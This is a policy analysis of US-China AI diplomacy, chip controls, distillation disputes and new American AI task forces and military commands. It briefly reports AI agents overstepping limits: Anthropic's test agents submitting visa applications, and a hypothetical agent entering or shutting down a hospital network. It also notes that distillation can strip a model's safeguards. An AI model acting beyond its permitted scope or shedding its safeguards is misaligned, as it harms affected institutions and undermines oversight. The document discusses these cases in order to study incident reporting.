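Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that many Americans find it hard to believe China isn't pursuing artificial general intelligence, and wonder whether its emphasis on practical applications is "a fake out" for a hidden programme. The newspaper reported that most insiders think Beijing's guidance to its companies shows what it really intends. But Chinese statements could not easily remove the suspicion, because someone who already expects deception can treat the absence of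 a visible programme as a sign that China has hidden it well.

### Chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent time on those chips in other countries. A Chinese developer might, for example, train a model in a Malaysian data centre without importing any hardware. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to overseas data centres that provide significant computing capacity to companies headquartered in China, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Existing data centres have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get approval. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which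 Washington considers likely points of diversion. It exempts certain recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), which reports these estimates, cautions that the effect of the curbs will depend on enforcement. It also describes a tacit bargain that had helped sustain the trade truce, in which Washington refrained from new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. Beijing could therefore complain of a broken bargain as well as lost computing power. American officials, in turn, thought China was sending rare-earth magnets too slowly.

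China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. In the newspaper's *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed American domestic politics, saying the Commerce Department had acted hastily under criticism from Congress and from within the government. His explanation is less alarming than a plan to contain China, but it gives Beijing little reason to trust an American promise, because the next domestic dispute could overturn that promise.

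China raised chips at the AI talks in Geneva, but the Americans kept them out of the talks in New York. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Kimmel would continue to keep export controls out of the AI talks because the two governments already discuss them in their economic talks.

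That separation was easier when different people ran the two sets of talks. Bessent and He Lifeng now run both, and Mint reported that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Even if chips were left off the agenda of the next AI session, He Lifeng would be discussing shared dangers with Bessent knowing that the Treasury had just tried to cut Chinese companies off from a good part of their computing power.

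The presidents still discussed AI three days later, despite the rule. In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* took this as a veiled reference to the new measures. The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The dispute may help explain why there were no public reports of a November session, but the farm-trade talks went ahead the following week, so Beijing was evidently not boycotting the trade teams.

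Some people have considered a deal in which the United States would ease its controls on chips in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer argues that Washington should reject any such deal. The difficulty of verification supports this view, because the United States could barely check whether China was keeping its promise and could not take the chips back once they arrived.

### Distillation

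Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. Researchers routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making large-scale distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, CyberScoop reported.

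Over the year, the accusation came to involve the Chinese government as well as companies. In April, a White House memo blamed Chinese actors but did not say that Beijing endorsed what they did. In September, twelve days before the talks, the agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

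China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day, and National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the answer in full. The ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said American developers' own reports show that they extensively distil Chinese models. It objected to American companies' user agreements, which exclude whole regions, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private commercial interests.

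The charge of a double standard has some merit if American companies do to Chinese models what they condemn Chinese companies for doing to theirs. But Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, while the American companies restrict access to theirs. The ministry's answer also does not address disguised requests. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies described these in detail.

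In the same statement, the ministry linked the dispute to the AI dialogue, saying China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on an equal basis but would take countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It did not demand that the accusation be withdrawn before the two sides met, and the New York session went ahead. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that later meetings could cover distillation.

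Whether models copied by distillation lose their safeguards would be a suitable topic for a safety dialogue. The White House said in April that the copying strips out the original model's security protections, so a distilled model might help a criminal whom the original would have refused. Officials could discuss how to test for this without agreeing on whether anyone had stolen anything.

### "Safety", "security" and "controllable"

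Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers usually use "safety" for preventing harm from a system's own behaviour and "security" for protecting it against attackers. An interpreter translating *anquan* into English has to choose between them, and the choice can change what a government appears to promise.

At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American researcher would probably take "controllable" to mean that people can stop the system. Kimmel warns that such terms can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats, as they have in cybersecurity. In the second sense, a Chinese model is more controllable if no foreign supplier can cut off its supply of chips.

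Both governments use "security" broadly. Chen Yixin warned in his September essay that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. US agencies issued the distillation complaint as a cybersecurity advisory, although much of it concerns commercial copying. In Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications accuses Washington of habitually confusing commercial competition with national security.

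If the two governments agreed to report "serious AI security incidents", both would include an agent that shut down a hospital. Beijing might also include an American chatbot that helped Chinese users organise a protest, which Washington would call free speech. Washington might include a large distillation campaign, which Beijing would call normal business. Each could then accuse the other of failing to report.

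Xiao Qian proposes talks on terminology, but these could easily take years. For the incident channel, it would be simpler to list events without characterizing them. Two governments can agree that an AI agent has entered a hospital's network even if they disagree about what "security" means.

### Experts who work for companies

Asia Society found that in both governments, different offices have the technical knowledge and the diplomatic authority. The problem is worse because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Singer wants US officials to consult developers closely to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets or national security information, but to keep in mind that the companies have their own interests.

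The experts' own interests are particularly awkward in these talks. Anthropic's engineers understand Claude better than anyone at the Treasury, but their chief executive campaigns for chip controls, and the company has accused three Chinese laboratories of fraud. China's obvious experts include people at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which American security agencies have publicly accused. If either side brought its best-informed people, the meeting could quickly turn into an argument about distillation.

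The companies also decide who may examine their models. According to a New York Times report cited by Semafor, Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, the model whose abilities helped bring the governments back to talks. The refusal was understandable, given the damage the model could do to computer networks, but it left Chinese experts to judge the danger largely from what Americans told them.

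Kimmel suggests asking companies, scientists and safety organisations for written comments before the talks, as Washington did for the Board of Trade after the May summit. This would require few resources and would leave decisions with officials. But public comments would not contain the confidential details that make company experts so useful, so negotiators would still need private briefings.

### What experienced negotiators think is possible

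Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel surveyed 13 people about twelve possible topics for official talks. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II talks. Respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress, and again on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

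Four topics led on the combined scores, and Kimmel lists them in this order:

1. Reducing the risk that AI models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
2. Biosecurity controls on models
3. Risks specific to non-state actors
4. Renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because officials can discuss them in technical terms and because the two governments' interests generally match. Neither government wants a terrorist group to build a biological weapon. The three also resemble the aim Bessent gave in May, which was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

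The former officials and the AI safety group broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, though the AI safety group considered the topics more urgent. They differed mainly on feasibility. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance. One of these, repairing open-source software, still missed the combined top four, so it must have scored lower on value or with the AI safety group.

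The survey is too small to support a precise ranking. If one of the seven former officials changed a score from 1 to 5, the group's average for that topic would rise by almost 0.6. Kimmel chose the former officials from personal contacts, and found the others through contacts and referrals. None of the former officials were Chinese, and Chinese officials might have ranked the topics quite differently. The gap between the groups is better evidence than the order of the topics, because it appears on almost every question. But people who keep attending unofficial talks presumably already believe in them, and former officials may give too much weight to the failures they remember.

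### The argument against talking

American sceptics argue that talks reward bad conduct, reveal weaknesses, produce empty statements and slow the country that is ahead.

Critics who say the talks reward China point to its slow enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments, and to distillation. They argue that inviting Beijing to talk leads it to conclude that such conduct has no consequences. This argument would be persuasive if the United States had made concessions to get the talks. But Washington accused the six companies shortly before the New York session and tightened its chip controls when the next session was due, so China does not seem to have gained much protection. The talks do give Beijing some prestige by helping it look like a responsible power, but they do the same for Washington.

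The fear of revealing weaknesses is better founded. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that even unofficial talks could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or unintentionally disclose what a country's systems can do. Singer proposes setting limits in advance. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, the testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They should not explain the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. These limits should work for prepared presentations, but are harder to enforce when an engineer answers an unexpected question. Notices about incidents carry less risk, because officials can agree on their contents beforehand.

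So far, the record mostly supports the sceptics' concern about empty statements. The September texts define no incidents, and the Shenzhen understanding has no agreed wording. Kimmel accepts that both governments may want to talk without acting, whether to fill out a list of summit results or to delay binding rules. Kimmel proposes a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information and moves on to technical cooperation. An empty statement does little harm if everyone knows it is empty, and no binding treaty is close enough for these talks to delay. The danger is that people start to rely on a channel that won't work. Lim and Kok recalled that in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

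Finally, sceptics say that the United States would lose its lead if it made agreements with China. Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, although he also said he was open to discussing shared risks. The sceptics' fear is almost the opposite of the Chinese fear that talks would keep China behind, but both can be reasonable because they concern different agreements.

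If China is six months behind the United States, an agreement never to go beyond today's American level would let China catch up in about six months, ending the American lead. If both countries instead agreed to halve their pace, China would need about twelve months to reach that level, and its government would feel that the agreement had held it back. A promise to report incidents has neither effect, since both countries could keep training models as fast as before. The objection is therefore serious for a pause or a limit on training, but weak for the channel the two governments have agreed on.

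### What Washington might learn

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends dialogue as serving America's own interests. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her telling an audience in San Francisco in July that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. Her argument makes the exposure of weaknesses a reason for Washington to talk. American companies already publish a good deal and American newspapers report much of the rest, so Washington may learn more from a frank conversation than Beijing does.

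Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it would also confirm the suspicions of sceptics in Beijing. If Chinese officials think the Americans are there to find weak points, they will send people who know little, and the Americans won't learn much from them.

The two governments may have more to discuss than they did in 2024. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described its results as similar to his company's. A commentary from Tsinghua University's CISS also says the two countries are starting to agree that AI safety is important. The Center for American Progress (2026), an American think tank, argues that the two governments should discuss loss of control despite their rivalry. Chinese diplomats would now find it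 harder to dismiss that subject as academic, because a laboratory in Shanghai is testing for extreme risks.

McGuire thinks the September results may be near the most the relationship allows. VOA reported him as saying that the United States is ahead in the AI race but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On that view, Washington has a lead to protect and Beijing has reason to wait for better terms, so neither will readily accept limits. McGuire still thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks. If he is right that the talks can achieve little more, the negotiators would do better to spend their next session deciding who answers the line and which events require a message than to reopen the question of how the world should govern AI.

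## The American plans: AI Force, Super Intelligence Force and Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon had already reorganised its AI work several times when Trump proposed an AI Force in September 2026. Its leaders wanted each new office to unite scattered projects, but the offices struggled to make the armed services follow their lead. That autumn's announcements added a civilian task force and plans for a military command.

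### The Pentagon's earlier offices

In June 2018 Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The services and defence agencies were running hundreds of AI projects with little contact between them, so they often duplicated each other's work or lacked the data and staff to turn prototypes into tools troops could use. The centre would build tools for all of them, such as software that predicts when a helicopter part will fail. The services had to coordinate with it on AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, but it could not order them to change or stop one. Congress later let the centre sign its own contracts, up to $75 million a year, a small fraction of the services' budgets.

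In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre, the department's data office, a small team of software engineers and a data analysis platform into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). AI projects had kept stalling because they lacked usable data, and the people responsible for data worked elsewhere. The new office reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, which brought it closer to the department's laboratories but placed it lower in the department's hierarchy.

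Plans for drones developed separately. The Biden administration launched the Replicator programme in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous aircraft, boats and ground vehicles by August 2025. It missed that goal, according to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Officials had chosen some systems that were unfinished or existed only as concepts. In exercises, software often failed to identify targets or to coordinate groups of vehicles, and one unmanned boat went out of control when its rudder malfunctioned.

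The Pentagon handed the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, with less than two years to deliver a reliable fleet. In mid-2026 it also created an office, the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems, to oversee all its drone programmes. That office now leads planning for Autonomous Warfare Command.

### From AI Force to Super Intelligence Force

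Trump floated the AI Force in a post on 19 September 2026. Graham (2026), in *Trump floats creating an ‘AI Force’*, reported that he likened it to the Space Force. Fifteen days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force instead. In between, he met the heads of the largest AI companies, and those who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made voluntary safety commitments that he called "morally binding". In the announcement, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he presented the task force as a follow-up to that accord.

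The Super Intelligence Force is a task force meant to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend what role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its leaders keep their other jobs. It is not one of the six armed services listed in federal law (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and Coast Guard).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He is a corporate lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He had held the intelligence post for two months when Trump picked him. The vice chairs are Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Besides Bessent, the members include Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth, according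 to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

Under its charter, the task force is to review the risks of AI and how companies already report hacks, breaches and other incidents to the government, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Officials told the Journal that risk would still be managed mainly through industry. Clayton has emphasised winning, telling the newspaper that "the risk of not being first is high".

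The task force has 120 days to report, but accounts differ on when that period began. MeriTalk mentions the 120 days when describing the task force's establishment on 4 October, and counting from that date gives a deadline of 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) dates the start to 15 October, when the members formally adopted the charter, which would move the deadline to 12 February. The difference may matter little, because the charter lets the White House extend the work or transfer it to a permanent agency.

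### The first meeting and incident reporting

The task force had its first case before it had formally met. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted visa applications in tests, the task force's leaders told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Clayton later said that officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems.

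The warning was stern for such a minor case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the State Department did not process any of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic had itself reported the matter to the government. A company that is made a public example after coming forward might wait longer to report next time, though the task force could answer that other companies needed the warning.

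At the 15 October meeting, the members assigned Michael to design a process for companies to report incidents. Stan describes it as an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Sacks, who takes part in the task force, co-chairs the council of advisers that will write it.

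Stan cites a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But two days later, Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. If the task force recommends it, Congress would probably have to pass a law, because the accord is voluntary and no existing federal statute clearly requires an AI developer to report an incident that harmed nobody.

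On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents, including those during training. The agencies must have written most of these practices before the task force met, so they are weak evidence of its influence. Michael's process will be a better test. How soon companies report incidents to Michael will partly determine what Washington can tell Beijing through the incident channel.

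### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has a separate body with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps investigations from interfering with each other, recommends enforcement priorities and writes guidance for prosecutors. It also advises on legislation and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

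Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss run the task force for Blanche. Its members include representatives from the FBI and the Justice Department's national security, criminal, civil and antitrust divisions. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI case and again before they file charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to public safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

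The task force also absorbed the staff and open matters of a group that Attorney General Pam Bondi had announced in January. Bondi's group existed to challenge state AI laws in court. That purpose is in tension with the administration's interest in prompt incident reporting, because California's SB 53 is one of the few American laws that already require it. If the Justice Department persuaded a court to strike down that requirement before a federal one replaced it, the federal government would know less about incidents than it does now.

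On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors consider such programmes when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. Weiss said companies should limit what their agents are authorised to do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. The guidance is the most concrete result so far from either task force, and it gives companies a reason to put safeguards in place before anything goes wrong. But prosecutors can use it only when they have a possible offence to investigate, and a company that keeps quiet about a harmless intrusion may not have committed one.

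### How the Space Force became a service

Trump had good reason to think of the Space Force as a model, since he had taken it from a public remark to a law in 21 months. He raised the idea in March 2018 and told the Pentagon in June to start work. In February 2019 he signed a directive asking for a legislative proposal. Congress then wrote its own version into the annual defence bill, which he signed on 20 December 2019.

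Even that was fast because much of the work predated Trump's remark. The House had voted for a Space Corps in 2017, but the Pentagon opposed it and the final bill left it out. The Air Force already had a Space Command with bases, satellites and about 16,000 military and civilian staff. The 2019 law turned that organisation into the new service, kept it inside the Department of the Air Force and gave its chief a place among the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Most of its first budget came from existing Air Force accounts.

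Trump could announce the Super Intelligence Force without Congress because he was only asking officials to meet and make recommendations. To make it an armed service, Congress would have had to pass a law adding it to the list of six, creating its ranks and chief, and funding it. Congress would also have had to decide whom to transfer, which is much harder for AI than for space. The Space Force was built from Air Force Space Command, but the people who work on AI are spread among intelligence units, supply depots, drone squadrons and research laboratories.

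| | Space Force | Super Intelligence Force | Autonomous Warfare Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of body | Armed service | Civilian interagency task force | Planned combatant command |
| Legal basis | Act of Congress, December 2019 | Trump's announcement and a charter | The president's existing power, with a new law for some of its authorities |
| People | About 16,000, from Air Force Space Command | Officials who keep their other jobs | A planning team; the services would supply forces |
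| Planned life | Permanent | 120 days, unless extended | Permanent, from October 2027 |

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Autonomous Warfare Command is the military body of the three, but as of early December 2026 it does not exist. Hegseth announced it on 30 September in a speech to junior officers and enlisted leaders at the Quantico Marine base. Daily Excelsior's *Hegseth announces 6 major initiatives to transform US military* (2026), which closely follows the Pentagon's release, describes a plan to establish a four-star functional combatant command, meaning one responsible for a type of mission, by 1 October 2027. Some headlines wrongly described the command as already launched or created.

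The idea came from the Senate as well as from Hegseth. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a robot warfare command led by a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

Hegseth presented the command as a response to the wars in Ukraine and Iran. He said Ukraine showed "the need for a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" more than the merits of any one type of drone. Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* reported that American forces had fired hundreds of costly interceptors at Iranian missiles and drones in the Iran war.

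The command's official mission, approved by the end of November, is to work with the services and industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. It also refers to "winning the cost exchange". A cost exchange compares what one side spends on an attack or defence with what the enemy spends to counter it. A country that fires million-dollar missiles at drones worth a few thousand dollars each loses the exchange even if every missile hits.

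This is an unusual mission for a combatant command, but it fits Hegseth's phrase "service-like authorities", since the new command would share some of the services' power over equipment, training and careers. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* lists drones, AI, and command and control systems in the command's portfolio. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up a component command, the part of a service that supplies and runs its forces under a combatant command. It remains unclear how much fighting the new command would direct itself and how much it would leave to the regional commanders.

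A team called Project Agincourt is doing the preparatory work. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger French army. Its chief executive, Owen West, is a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who is on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. Its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL senior chief who has developed unmanned boats and aircraft. Both report directly to Hegseth and also lead the drone office.

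National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the office can already recommend shifting money between programmes, shape the services' priorities and try out a new way of buying equipment, which Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition". In an ordinary programme, officials write requirements, hold a competition and deliver the winning product to troops years later. Under the new method, frontline units would work with developers from the start, test early versions and have more say over the money. The office will stay small, and the services will keep most of the funds and contracts.

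West and Strasiser set the next deadlines in a memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They wanted to send instructions to the armed forces and direct the services on new careers in robotics by 4 December. They planned to discuss the command's extra powers with Congress by the end of the year and to have a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command should be able to do a basic version of its job, which the Pentagon calls "initial operational capability", by October 2027.

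### What Congress has to approve

Reports disagree about whether Trump needs Congress to create the command. Vincent and The Vanguard USA say he does. National Law Review cites section 161 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which lets a president establish a combatant command and notify Congress within 60 days. Trump used this power in 2019 to re-establish Space Command. National Law Review's reading is the better one because it rests on the statute and a recent example. It also explains why Hegseth could set a date before any bill had passed.

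Congress still controls much of what would make the Autonomous Warfare Command different. The Senate must confirm a four-star commander, and the command would probably need legislation to get buying powers and a separate budget like those of Special Operations Command. Congress wrote those powers into the 1986 law that created Special Operations Command, which it passed over Pentagon resistance because it thought the services had neglected special forces.

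Section 917 of the Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would similarly authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The command would have its own budget line, component commands, career paths and authority to run operational tests, but narrower buying powers than Hegseth wants. The House bill, which passed in July by 216 votes to 212, has no such provision. The Senate bill failed a procedural vote that month, and the full Senate has not taken it up since.

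Staff from the two Armed Services committees are trying to negotiate a compromise. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that both bills will expire if they fail to do so by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers takes office. In early December, the House committee's Republican chair signalled that the command faced difficulty, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* called its prospects in the defence bill tenuous.

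Funding is a separate problem. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that the start-up funds depended on a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, but the House budget plan allowed for only $60 billion over ten years, and the Senate had not adopted a plan. By early December, Defense Daily described the effort as apparently at a dead end. A stopgap law also keeps the Pentagon at last year's funding until 11 December and generally stops it from starting new programmes.

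West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass a law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could, for example, let the command sign contracts on the department's behalf, but he could not give it its own budget, because only Congress can appropriate money. The command might therefore open on time as a headquarters that has to ask the services for most of what it needs, much like the AI centre of 2018.

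The timing also gives the Democrats more influence over the command. A nomination in January would go to a Senate they control, and the command is due to open on the first day of the 2028 budget year, for which they will write the bills. They will not necessarily block it, since the Senate committee's bill had some Democratic votes. But Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has said that oversight of the Pentagon will be his party's first priority on the committee, and has called for a strategy that does not need a defence budget above $1 trillion.

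### Arguments for a separate body

Supporters' strongest argument is about procurement. When each service chooses its own drones, an Army aircraft may be unable to exchange data with a Navy boat, and each manufacturer has several customers with different requirements. Replicator struggled to make drones from different companies work together. A single buyer could require common software and order enough drones to lower prices. The Switchblade 600, an attack drone that the Pentagon bought widely under Replicator, costs about $100,000, far more than the smaller drones Ukraine uses.

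The present plan only partly delivers this, because the services would keep most of the money. A single buyer can also make a larger mistake than any of several buyers would have made. Replicator was a central effort, and some of its worst choices came from officials who picked systems that did not yet work.

Another argument is that a command with its own specialists would be less likely to lose them. A soldier who becomes expert with drones may return to an ordinary unit after two years, and promotion boards may prefer officers who followed a traditional path. The Army recently ordered an experimental drone battalion in Europe to become conventional infantry again, and lawmakers from both parties asked why. Army technology chief Alex Miller replied that the unit was always meant to be temporary, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates LaNeve to Lead Army Amid Autonomous Systems Push*.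 Even if that is right, the soldiers in it had reason to wonder whether the Army would value their new skills.

But the services can create specialist careers without a new command, and Hegseth has already ordered them to. The Army is also expanding its drone and robotics jobs. Hegseth's orders may not outlast his time in office, and he gives this as a reason to go further. He said at Quantico that civilian leaders can provide urgency, but "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures".

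Speed is the reason officials mention most. Drone designs in Ukraine can become obsolete within months as the other side learns to jam them, so an American programme that takes five years will deliver too late. Putting engineers beside the units that use their products should speed up development. However, organisation was only one cause of the earlier delays. Replicator's software did not reliably recognise targets, and a new headquarters will not fix that. Creating one also takes senior people away from other work for at least a year.

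### Arguments against

The most basic objection to an AI Force is that AI is a method every part of the armed forces uses, whereas space is a place. The Space Force could take over satellites and their operators without leaving large gaps elsewhere, but an AI Force that took over AI would take tools away from intelligence analysts, mechanics and pilots. Nextgov, a trade publication, reported in July that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools, had almost 1.7 million users, which is too many to move sensibly into one service.

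Trump's decision to set up a task force avoided this problem. Autonomous Warfare Command avoids some of it, because drones and robots are easier to separate from the rest of the force than AI is. But the Air Force and Navy are developing drones to fly beside crewed fighters, and the Navy plans to launch an unmanned tanker from its carriers. A pilot who depends on a drone for protection will want it to be under the pilot's own commander. So the services would keep many of the most important systems, or the command would have to lend them back.

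The best-supported objection is duplication. The drone office, the Defense Innovation Unit, Project Agincourt, a Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare and the services already work on overlapping problems. On 1 October, the day after Hegseth's speech, the acting Army secretary issued instructions for an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and for a single official to oversee the Army's purchases of autonomous systems. Hegseth also announced at Quantico that he would cut 20% of generals and admirals, which fits poorly with a plan for another four-star headquarters.

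Supporters can reply that Agincourt exists to replace this patchwork, and that some overlap is unavoidable while old and new organisations run side by side. They can also point to Special Operations Command, which has specialists from all the services without absorbing the services' own infantry, ships and aircraft. The reply would be more convincing if the Pentagon had named the offices it intends to close, but so far it has mostly announced new ones.

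There is also a risk that vendors will have too much influence. Hegseth wants entrepreneurs to work beside troops, which probably improves equipment. He has also asked Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril, to lead Project Meridian with Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House. Their report, due on 28 January 2027, will identify gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Anduril sells some of the likely solutions, and this conflict of interest would cost more money if one buyer had authority over the whole force.

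### Who tests the systems

None of these bodies has safety as its main job. Their roles on paper are as follows.

| Body | Testing or safety role | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Guidance and tools for testing military AI | Cannot stop a service from using a system |
| Super Intelligence Force | Reviews risks and is designing a reporting process for companies | Tests nothing and can only recommend |
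| Justice Department task force | Encourages companies to limit, monitor and test their systems | Acts mainly through cases about suspected offences |
| Pentagon drone office | Tests technology during development | Also responsible for getting it to troops quickly |
| Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare | Tests systems in realistic use | Also trains with them and deploys them |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Would choose systems by their results | Its approved mission does not mention safety |

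Development tests check whether a system works as designed, such as whether a drone can recognise a tank in fog. Operational tests check whether ordinary troops can use it effectively in realistic conditions. According to National Law Review, the drone office is responsible for development tests and the joint task force for operational tests. Both organisations have a stake in the results, because a failed test would delay equipment they want to deliver.

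The leaders of Project Agincourt have promised that the military will choose what to buy based on evidence. In their letter to industry, quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, they name competitions, exercises and combat performance as the tests that matter, and add that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". After Replicator, this is an improvement on choosing drones from manufacturers' descriptions. Report's *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027* (2026), citing a Pentagon statement, confirms that systems that perform badly would be dropped.

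Results in exercises and combat are good evidence of whether a weapon usually works, but they can easily miss rare and serious errors. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in every 1,000 engagements. An exercise with 100 engagements would have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of revealing no such error. Testers would need about 3,000 engagements to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Few exercises are that large, so the fault could easily first appear in combat, where the wrong target might be a civilian bus or a Chinese ship.

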